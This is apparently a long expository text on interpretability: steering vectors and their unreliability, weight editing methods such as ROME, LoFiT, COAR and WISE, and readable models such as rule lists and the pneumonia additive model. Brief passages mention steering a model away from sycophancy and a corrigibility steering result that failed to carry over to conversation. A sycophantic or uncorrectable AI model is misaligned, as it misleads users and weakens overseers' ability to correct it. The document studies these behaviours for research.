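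These numbers are small, come from 50 prompts per behaviour and have no margins of error, so differences of 0.01 mean little. Pres and colleagues acknowledged that answers written by GPT-4 may be unlike anything Llama would write, so their test only partly meets their own first requirement. The corrigibility example is a single exchange, but it shows that a good multiple-choice result can fail to carry over to conversation.

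### Results across tasks and models

*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of obtaining a steering vector. To get a function vector, researchers find the attention heads that contribute most to a task (20 in this paper) and add up the heads' average activations. An in-context vector comes from contrasting examples, much as in CAA, and requires no knowledge of which components matter.

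Brumley and colleagues tested both on Llama 2 7B models. Some tasks required a precise answer, such as capitalising a word or naming a country's capital. Others required a change of tone, such as making a toxic sentence polite or a negative review positive. The table gives three of the results.

| Task | No steering | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
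| Remove toxicity | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Turn a negative review positive | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |

Function vectors did better on all the precise tasks, and in-context vectors did better on both changes of tone. MINT's organisers started from the problem of toxicity. Function vectors, which were found by looking for a mechanism, made toxicity worse on average, although their results varied greatly between runs.

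The in-context vectors scored high but made the text less fluent. On the review task, a measure of variety in the text fell from 3.52 to 2.37, so the output was much more repetitive. Some replies to toxic sentences were little more than line breaks and stray labels. The scores probably also overstate how well the method worked, because Brumley and colleagues did not grade the most repetitive outputs. A different format for the examples restored much of the fluency but weakened the steering somewhat. Format also mattered on the precise tasks. With another style of example, the in-context vector scored 25.9% on capitalisation, slightly worse than no steering.

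The choice of model matters just as much. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), which ICML lists as a poster at the Actionable Interpretability workshop, tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, overwrite a model's activations with ones recorded while it read worked examples. If they work, the model should perform about as well as if it had seen the examples. Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, including antonyms and translation, and counted how often each method recovered a given share of the accuracy that five examples in the prompt would produce.

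| Method | At least half recovered | At least 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% of model–task pairs | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

These are optimistic figures, since Da Silva and colleagues picked the best layer for each model and task.

Their third method, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual by contrasting the model's predictions at its final layer with those at an earlier one. On one measure of truthfulness, it raised the accuracy of the original 7B Llama model from 26% to 32%, but it left the accuracy of most newer models unchanged and lowered that of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. DoLa relies on the right answer emerging gradually across layers. In the models that Da Silva and colleagues examined, right and wrong answers became likely at the same layer, so the contrast provided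 little information.

None of these three methods adds a difference of means, so the study does not directly show how reliable CAA is. Other researchers have found similar problems with CAA. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which CAA and related methods worked on average but had no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) says that results also vary with the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer, and that early optimism about steering has been dampened.

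*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares many steering methods. It finds that stronger steering generally has larger side effects, and that a method's advantage over prompting can disappear once side effects are taken into account. On unfamiliar prompts, the intended effect often persisted while the side effects grew. Methods that learn the intervention from data tended to balance the intended effect and side effects better than methods that compute it directly, such as CAA.

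### From a working intervention to a mechanism

Successful steering may not be evidence of understanding. If adding a "politeness" vector makes a model polite, the vector may not be the model's representation of politeness, even though it seems to be.

The restaurant network shows why this does not follow. Its score ignores h₂ and uses only h₁, which mixes all three kinds of word. The vectors (0.5, −1), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 7) therefore have exactly the same effect on every recommendation. A researcher who derived (0.5, −1) from complaints about slow service, and saw those complaints lose their influence, might wrongly conclude that the network has a direction for slow service and uses it to make recommendations.

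Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) made the general version of this argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small changes, the effect of steering on the output is roughly α × Jv, where J is the matrix describing how the output responds to each activation. If v₀ is any direction for which Jv₀ = 0, then v + v₀ has the same effect as v, and there are infinitely many such vectors. In the restaurant network, J is (1, 0) and v₀ can be any vector whose first number is zero.

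The tests covered two language models and five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. Adding a random direction at right angles to the steering vector barely changed how classifiers rated the text. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below 0.2, the usual cutoff for a negligible effect. Vectors computed by different methods for the same trait also had similar effects, even though they often pointed in very different directions.

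The experiments are weaker than the mathematics. A random direction at right angles to v may still affect the model. The paper's own measurements suggest that such directions did affect Qwen. Steering for formality shifted the next-token scores by 43.7 on average, and adding the random direction shifted them by a further 40.9. The outputs therefore differed a good deal in ways the classifiers did not detect. Similar ratings for two very different vectors could also mean that neither had much effect. Still, the central point holds, because a change in behaviour is compatible with many explanations.

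Researchers usually answer this objection by comparing the steering vector with random directions of the same length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) showed in *SteerCheck* that this comparison rules out little. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to anything meaningful, so it is easy to beat. They steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy and, in tests they had fixed in advance, compared the vector with 960 alternatives, all scaled to disturb the model's answers to unrelated prompts by the same amount.

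None of 320 random directions had as large an effect as the real vector, nor did any of 320 others drawn from the eight directions in which activations varied most. For the strictest comparison, Luo and colleagues kept the original prompt pairs but randomly chose which prompt in each pair counted as the wanted one. Four of the 320 vectors made this way had a larger effect than the real one, so the real vector failed their 1% threshold, though it would have passed at 5%.

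That failure is hard to interpret because all four vectors pointed in much the same direction as the original (their cosine similarity to it was between 0.80 and 0.93, where 1 means the same direction). In the restaurant reviews, for example, both pairs differ by (1, −2). Swapping a pair turns its difference into (−1, 2), so any average of the two differences lies on the same line or is zero. The control therefore retains much of what it should remove. Luo and colleagues concluded that their vector had a real effect, but that they could not show the effect was specific to sycophancy. They later ran the same tests on four other cases, and three passed, including steering from English to French in two models, so the standard can be met.

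*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats steering as evidence that a direction has a causal influence, but not as an explanation of the behaviour. That assessment is about right. Steering provides stronger evidence than a probe but weaker evidence than the swapping experiments, which tested whether the adding network gave an exact number. Making text more polite is a less demanding test, because many different mechanisms could do it.

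Work on function vectors shows that mechanistic knowledge can help with steering, but that steering can also succeed without it. Brumley and colleagues found that function vectors worked best on tasks in which the selected heads had a large causal effect, so the analysis partly predicted when steering would succeed. But Da Silva and colleagues found a case in which steering worked even though the method's assumption that a few heads carry the task did not hold. When Mistral 7B named the capitals of countries, the vector had no effect until it combined 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads.

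Predictions made before steering are more informative. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tests a measure of how directly a concept in the activations feeds into the model's choice of words. In each of five models, the measure's correlation with the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 across 24 groups of concepts. Some concepts were present in the activations but had no such link to the output, and steering them did nothing. This is knowledge about the model's last step, from concept to word, but not about how the model arrived at the concept.

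In *The Current State of Interpretability and Ideas for Scaling Up*, the opening talk at MINT, Atticus Geiger (2024) applied a similar standard to SAEs, then the dominant tool. He argued that they don't use the tools and theories of causality, which he considers essential to mechanistic understanding. The training formula given earlier supports his point, because neither of its terms depends on what the network does next. Geiger proposed using interventional data instead, meaning the activations a model produces after a researcher has changed something inside it.

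Supporters of SAEs can answer that researchers are free to test the features causally after training, and that the features do provide control. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, the proposed method outperformed a standard steering baseline on six of the seven question types. But this result measures a change in behaviour, so it does not settle whether the model itself uses those features.

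## Editing a model by changing its weights

A steering vector has no effect once a developer stops adding it, so a lasting change, such as a corrected fact, has to go into the weights. **Model editing** means changing a small part of a model's weights so that one fact or behaviour changes and the rest does not. Keeping the rest unchanged is the hard part, as fine-tuning the restaurant network showed.

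Researchers usually judge an edit by three tests. Suppose they want a model to place the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, in Paris. (They often use false facts because the model can't already believe them.)

- The edit takes: the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris".
- It holds under paraphrase: the model also gives Paris when the question has a different wording.
- Unrelated facts stay put: other Seattle landmarks are still in Seattle.

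The MINT workshop's call for papers listed targeted editing alongside low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small correction to the weights on examples of the desired behaviour. Low-rank fine-tuning needs no explanation of how the model works, so an editing method based on such an explanation has to compete with a method that doesn't need one.

### How a rank-one edit works

The best-known editing method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They began by looking for the place where a model stores a fact, using a procedure called causal tracing:

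1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its activations. It predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle", so that it loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the recorded activations, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers. Do this for each layer and each position in the sentence.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, MLP layers accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6.

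Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that the middle MLP layers work like a lookup table. A vector that represents the subject (the key, k) goes in, and a vector that represents facts about it (the value, v) comes out. A matrix of weights, W, turns one into the other, so storing a new fact means changing W until it turns k into a new v. A simplified version of the update is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

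In the smallest useful example, W is the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. The key for the Space Needle is k = (1, 0), and the value for Paris is v = (0, 1).

1. The old output for the key is Wk = (1, 0).
2. The gap between the new value and the old one is v − Wk = (−1, 1).
3. Multiplying the gap by kᵀ gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Dividing by kᵀk changes nothing, since kᵀk = 1.
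4. Adding this to W gives W′, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The edit is called rank-one because every column of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector, the gap. The output for any input x therefore changes by the gap times the overlap between x and the key. Here that overlap is the first number in x.

| Input | Overlap with k | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the Space Needle | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
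| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a similar subject | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit works, and the unrelated subject does not change. But the edit also unintentionally moves the similar subject, perhaps another Seattle landmark, most of the way towards Paris. Such side effects occur whenever the subjects' keys overlap.

The published method reduces the damage by weighting the overlap. It replaces kᵀ with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, and the divisor with (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, where C is a matrix that records which keys are common in a sample of Wikipedia text. If (0.6, 0.8) were by far the most common key, the overlap would become roughly x₁ − 0.75x₂. This is 1 for the Space Needle and 0 for the similar subject, whose output now stays at (0.6, 0.8), but −0.75 for the unrelated subject, whose output changes from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25). With only two dimensions, an edit can protect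 just one other direction. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so an edit can protect far more directions, but the method still has to favour some keys over others.

ROME computes k by averaging the layer's activations at the last token of the subject's name over texts with random openings. For v, it searches for a vector that makes the model give the new answer while changing the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" as little as possible.

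Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false facts. This table gives some of the results for GPT-2 XL, as the percentage of cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to the desired answer than to the alternative. For neighbouring subjects, the desired answer is the original one.

| Method | Edit takes | Holds under paraphrase | Neighbours stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
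| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning either changed facts about related subjects or failed to generalise, while ROME did well on all three tests. One edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After the ROME edit, the model still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy and astrophysics, but two competing methods moved him to medicine too. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. Edits also worked in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris won't necessarily name it when asked for a Paris landmark.

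### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues saw ROME's success as support for their explanation. Edits generalised best in the middle layers that tracing had identified, and they concluded that they understood both where the model stores facts and how. Their comparison used averages over many facts, while *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison one fact at a time.

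Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already knew. They then used ROME to replace each fact at several different layers and scored the result as

rewrite score = (new answer's probability after − before) / (1 − before)

If a fact is best edited where it is stored, edits should score higher at layers where tracing found a large effect. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits to layers 4–9 still changed them.

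This is partly because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL and other editing methods. They also tried different editing goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The relationship between tracing and editing success was strongest when they designed the edit to resemble tracing, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to recover the right answer. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

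They suggest this happens because information builds up over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, which fits this result well. Tracing may therefore correctly locate a fact during a normal run without showing which layer to edit. It was still useful because it led Meng and colleagues to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works best.

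Research since then has mostly supported Hase and colleagues, with some exceptions. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed one fact about the Eiffel Tower at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt, so tracing did not identify a single layer to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In one such model, LLaDA, tracing results and editing success were almost perfectly correlated across layers (0.98). In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33 because edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested. The paper's editing method chooses its layers by trying them out.

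### Selecting attention heads before fine-tuning

At MINT, the NeurIPS programme included two spotlight talks, one after the other, in which finding the right components did seem to help. In the first, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) presented *LoFiT*, short for localized fine-tuning. It works in two steps:

1. Attach an adjustable multiplier to the activations of every attention head and train the multipliers on a few hundred examples of a task, with a penalty that keeps most of them small. Keep the heads whose multipliers changed most, between 3% and 10% of the total.
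2. Discard the multipliers and train one vector for each selected head, which the model then adds to that head's activations.

The result combines steering and editing. The original weights stay frozen and the model adds a constant vector, as in steering, but training sets the vector, which becomes a permanent part of the model.

Yin and colleagues tested LoFiT on truthfulness, questions about family relationships, and questions about the consequences of an invented fact. With 3% of the heads in Llama 2 7B, its average score was 74.3%, compared with 46.4% for Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), the probe-based steering method, and 38.8% for the unmodified model. With 10% of the heads, it scored 74.1%, against 72.6% for low-rank fine-tuning, and it trained about 12,000 parameters instead of 4.2 million. Low-rank fine-tuning did slightly better on Gemma 7B, so LoFiT's advantage is more in the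 number of trained parameters than in accuracy. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on truthfulness with LoFiT left its average on three sets of general questions about the same (60.5%, from 60.0%), while low-rank fine-tuning lowered it to 58.8%.

To test how much the choice of heads matters, Yin and colleagues also ran the second step on randomly selected heads. Over three models and three tasks, the average was 69.4% with random heads and 73.4% with LoFiT's. The unmodified models averaged about 38%, so training vectors for random heads produced almost nine-tenths of the gain. The choice mattered most for truthfulness, where LoFiT's heads scored 58.1% in Llama 2 7B and random ones 46.6%. The difference was small on family relationships, and random heads did slightly better there in Llama 2 13B.

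Wang and Veitch (2025) looked more closely at truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They used probes to select 16 of Alpaca 7B's 1,024 attention heads, as ITI does. When they added ITI's vectors, the selected heads clearly outperformed random ones. This may be weaker evidence than it appears that the selected heads encode truthfulness, because ITI computes its vectors from the same activations that the probes use, and those vectors may be poor ones for other heads.

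To rule this out, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads then worked about as well as fine-tuning without restricting the heads, but editing random heads often worked just as well. They then trained edits for 24 randomly chosen heads, one head at a time. Five of these edits matched the best results, though none of the five heads had stood out in the probing. If editing any one of several unrelated heads can make the model truthful, a successful edit to one of them is no reason to think that truthfulness is located there.

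The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Yin and colleagues compared random and selected heads on multiple-choice questions, whereas Wang and Veitch mainly scored the answers that the model wrote. Wang and Veitch also found a small advantage for the selected heads on multiple choice. They studied one behaviour in one model, so other behaviours may be more localised. LoFiT selects heads by training multipliers on the task itself, while probing looks for information in the activations. LoFiT's method is a sensible way to decide where to train, but it doesn't show what the selected heads compute.

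### Predicting the effect of removing components

In the other spotlight talk, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) presented *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They wanted to predict how a model's output on a given input would change if they removed some of its components. Their method, COAR, removes a random set of components (by setting their weights to zero), records the output, and repeats this many thousands of times. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

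predicted output = constant + sum of the scores of the components that remain

Every component gets one score for each input. A real network does not simply add up its components' effects, so the formula might not have worked. Shah and colleagues tested it by removing new random sets of components from an image classifier with 22,720 components, each a filter that responds to some visual pattern. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.65, compared with 0.34 for the best alternative.

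To edit the model, they removed components whose scores on the images they wanted to affect were very different from their scores on a sample of other images. Removing eight of the 22,720 filters reduced the classifier's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, with no loss of overall accuracy. In another experiment, they added a blue square to half of the aeroplane pictures used to train a smaller classifier. Adding the square to test pictures then cut accuracy from 89% to 37%, and removing 25 filters raised it back to 84%. On a dataset of faces, removing 26 filters raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 47% to 85%, but overall accuracy fell by 5%.

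These results seem to contradict Hase and colleagues, because locating the right components did lead to successful edits. The difference is that COAR predicts the effect of removing components and the edit removes them, so the analysis and the edit concern the same intervention. Causal tracing, by contrast, restores activations in a damaged run, while ROME rewrites weights. The COAR edits worked even though its scores don't show what any of the eight filters detects or why a network needs them to recognise a fence. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that removal is probably not the best way to edit a model, and they tried these edits only on image models.

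### A thousand edits in a row

A model in use would need many corrections, and edits that work well individually can interfere with one another. In the 2×2 example, an editor could use the same formula to move the similar subject's output from (0, 1.4) back to (0.6, 0.8), a change of (0.6, −0.6). Because the Space Needle's key overlaps with the similar subject's by 0.6, this repair would also change the Space Needle's output from (0, 1) to (0.36, 0.64), undoing 36% of the original edit.

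Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured this in *WISE*, a poster at MINT. They edited Llama 2 7B repeatedly and averaged its scores on the three tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ROME, the average fell from 0.88 after one edit to 0.67 after ten, 0.16 after 100 and 0.01 after 1,000. By then the model had lost its original knowledge as well as the new facts.

Their own method, WISE, avoids overwriting the original weights by copying one matrix from an MLP layer and making all the edits in the copy. For each question, a router multiplies the layer's activations by the difference between the copy and the original, and uses the copy only if the resulting vector is longer than a threshold. In the 2×2 example, the length is 1.41 for the Space Needle, 0.85 for the similar subject and 0 for the unrelated one. With a threshold of 1, the router would use the copy for the Space Needle, which places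 it in Paris, and the original matrix for the other two. WISE also trains the copy so that edited and unrelated questions fall on different sides of the threshold. To limit conflicts among the edits, it divides them into groups, trains each group on a random subset of the weights and merges the results.

Wang and colleagues reported these scores after 1,000 edits:

| Method | Edit takes | Holds under paraphrase | Unrelated facts stay put |
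|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT, ROME's successor, with edits in batches | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning designed for continual learning | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| GRACE, which looks up stored corrections | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

WISE is the only one that does reasonably well on all three, though almost a quarter of its edits fail. Its performance drops further as edits accumulate. After 3,000 edits, the better of two versions averaged 0.73, while a version with a perfect router would have reached 0.82. Much of the loss therefore comes from misrouted questions.

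More recent evaluations suggest that figures like these may be too favourable. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested editing methods on ordinary question answering, using questions the model had got wrong, and found that the methods failed badly when edits were made one after another. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) showed that the ranking of methods can change with the metric, the way of scoring answers and the number of edits made at once. A manual check in the same paper found that a popular scoring method, which looks for the right words in the output, tends to count wrong answers as right.

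*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) raises a more fundamental doubt about whether edited models learn new facts. In one experiment, researchers edited a model with a statement and then asked it the negated question, or edited it with a negated statement and then asked the plain question. A model that had learned the fact should rarely give the edited answer to the opposite question. The paper concludes that most of the apparent success comes from shortcuts that push the model towards certain words whatever the question means. An edit that relies on such shortcuts could still pass all three usual tests, since none of them involves negation.

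### Control without a correct explanation

As with steering, an edit can succeed even though the explanation behind it is wrong, as Wang and Veitch found for the heads selected by probing. An explanation can also be right but irrelevant to the edit, as may be true of causal tracing in GPT-J.

Editing can often succeed with only a partial explanation of how a model works. Wang and colleagues wrote that how these models retrieve stored knowledge remains an open question. They put WISE's copy in a mid-to-late layer because earlier research suggested that the first layers handle simpler features of language and later layers more advanced ones. Their tests supported the choice, since layer 26 worked well and the earliest and last layers failed. ROME began as a way to test an explanation of how models store facts, which came from causal tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which covers edits to a model's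 moral judgements, applies ROME at a software package's default layer without causal tracing.

A successful edit can still support a claim about location if equally good attempts elsewhere fail, and some models may pass that test. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a model with a separate memory, in which a single site supplies between 93% and 98% of the weight when the model looks up a fact. Intervening at the wrong site leaves the model's recall intact. However, this memory has built-in addresses, which ordinary language models lack. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that facts may also be a special case. Researchers have concentrated on them because a fact has a clear subject, a clear answer and established tests, so it is uncertain how far the findings about location apply to skills or habits.

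## Models that are interpretable by design

A model is **interpretable by design** if a person can read its whole computation, as they can with a short list of rules. Steering, editing and circuit analysis start instead from a trained model that nobody can read. The organisers of the workshop Interpretable AI: Past, Present and Future argued that developers should design models that give truthful and complete explanations by default, because explanations produced after training may be unfaithful.

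The organisers treated the matter as open. They described a spectrum from decision trees and simple formulas to huge neural networks with a few readable parts, and placed mechanistic interpretability at the far end. To connect researchers across this spectrum, the call that Yadav circulated asked for mechanistic papers, comparisons of methods, and studies of when the law should require readable models. The discussion questions included when to use a readable model and when to explain an unreadable one, and how to choose between several readable models.

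Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, who gave the first talk, had already made the best-known case for readable models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defined a black box as a model that is either too complicated for anyone to understand or secret because a company owns it. She made three claims:

- Explanations of black boxes do not match what the black boxes compute.
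- Readable models are often just as accurate.
- People need faithful reasons when a decision can cost someone their freedom or health.

If all three are true, a developer facing a high-stakes decision should build a readable model and not try to explain an unreadable one.

### Can an explanation match a black box?

Rudin's first claim is that any explanation of a black box must differ from the model somewhere. If an explanation matched perfectly, it would be the same model in a readable form, and nobody would need the original. When the two agree on 90% of cases, a user can't tell whether a particular case is in the other 10%.

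Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs perfectly may not show how the model calculates them. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, estimates the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a score based on those two alone could produce the same pattern. ProPublica's formula summarised the scores but did not show how COMPAS calculated them.

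Rudin's argument applies to explanations that imitate a whole model. A statement that describes only part of a model can be exactly true, such as the finding that h₂ has no effect on the restaurant network's output. Mechanistic researchers make claims of this kind and test them by intervening on the model, so her argument does not show that such claims must fail. The evidence from practice is more favourable to her, since the two GPT-2 circuits that Shi and colleagues examined failed every strict test.

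Partial explanations can also leave out what matters. Rudin's example is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image a classifier relied on. For one photograph of a dog, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" looked almost the same.

### Accuracy on tables of data

Rudin's main example of an accurate readable model is a rule list, which an algorithm called CORELS produced from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

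1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the method adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The resulting list had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

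This is less impressive than it sounds, because experts designed COMPAS from surveys, without a learning algorithm. A 2018 credit-risk contest was a better test. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but according to Rudin, interpretable models performed just as well, and one she helped build won a prize. The slides for *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (Boner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) list eight datasets on reoffending and credit. On each one, a decision tree with four to ten leaves matched the accuracy of black boxes.

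Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that are about equally accurate on a given dataset. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model. The abstract of her workshop talk, *The Marriage of Noise and Simplicity*, connects this to noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes that no model can predict.

The restaurant reviews show how noise helps simple models. Suppose that all eight kinds of review are equally common, and that the network's formula is exactly how diners decide whether to recommend a restaurant. The one-word rule "recommend if the review praises the food" gives the wrong answer only for the review with all three kinds of word. Now suppose that some diners' verdicts flip at random:

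| Verdicts that flip | Accuracy of the full formula | Accuracy of the one-word rule | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 87.5% | 12.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 72.5% | 7.5 |
| 40% | 60% | 57.5% | 2.5 |

A gap of 2.5 points is hard to detect with a few hundred reviews, and a complicated model is also more likely to fit random variation in the data. Analysts who see their models do worse on new data then restrict themselves to simpler ones. A larger share of the models they consider will then be about equally good. Semenova, Chen and colleagues call this share the Rashomon ratio in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise*. Lesia Semenova, who worked on both papers about noise, was also one of the workshop's organisers.

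This makes it plausible that accurate, readable models exist for noisy data, but it doesn't guarantee one for any particular problem. Rudin acknowledged that finding one is computationally hard and requires people who know the subject, whom many organisations lack. She also limited her claim to data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests.

### The pneumonia model

The best-documented example of the value of readable models comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one of the datasets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, had 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher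 risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

The project's researchers nevertheless decided not to use the neural network on patients. They had also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. But a hospital that followed the rule would have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

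The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned to treat asthma as protective, and they knew several ways to remove that pattern. They worried about similar patterns that they couldn't see. For example, pregnant women might also receive prompt treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma, because they could correct it by changing one weight.

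Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and used a **generalised additive model**:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each fᵢ is a curve that converts one fact about the patient, xᵢ, into points of risk. The function g converts the probability to a scale on which the points can be added, here the log odds. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is a logistic regression.

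To make a prediction, the model adds up the points and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A baseline risk of about 10% corresponds to −2.2 points, and being over 85 adds about 0.35. Suppose that asthma subtracts 0.3 (an invented figure, since the paper shows the asthma term only as a graph). For an 86-year-old with asthma whose other terms add up to zero, a doctor could leave the asthma term alone, remove it or redraw it:

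| Asthma term | Total | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3, as learned | −2.15 | 10.4% |
| 0, removed | −1.85 | 13.6% |
| +0.3, redrawn by a doctor | −1.55 | 17.5% |

If the hospital admitted everyone with a predicted risk above 12%, it would send this patient home under the original model and admit them after either repair. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so removing one does not bias the predictions as a whole.

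Caruana and colleagues also allowed some terms to depend on two facts at once, which a doctor can read as a heat map. For example, cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. The final model had 46 single terms and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. They compared it with other methods on this task and on a larger one, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days:

| Model | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
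|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

On these pneumonia data, the 1990s neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, which puts it roughly level with the additive model. The test set had only about 470 deaths, so differences of 0.01 may be due to chance. Caruana and colleagues gained readability with no visible loss of accuracy, but these results do not show how an additive model would have done on the project's other dataset, where the neural network had its large lead.

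### What a doctor can see and change

The curves revealed problems that the 1990s researchers had not reported. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because those patients received earlier or more intensive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learned the pattern for chest pain too, but nobody knew because the rule-based system had no rule about it. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led Caruana and colleagues to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever compiled the data had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

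According to the 2019 review *Interpretable machine learning*, a hospital that used the model without inspecting it would have given pneumonia patients with asthma lower priority.

A wrong term is harder to correct than to notice. The data cannot show how many points asthma should add, so a doctor has to judge the new value. The test set cannot be used to confirm the correction either, because the asthma patients in it had the same intensive care. A corrected model would probably score slightly worse on them. Removing the asthma term may also leave some of the error if other terms, such as the one for chronic lung disease, partly capture the same effect.

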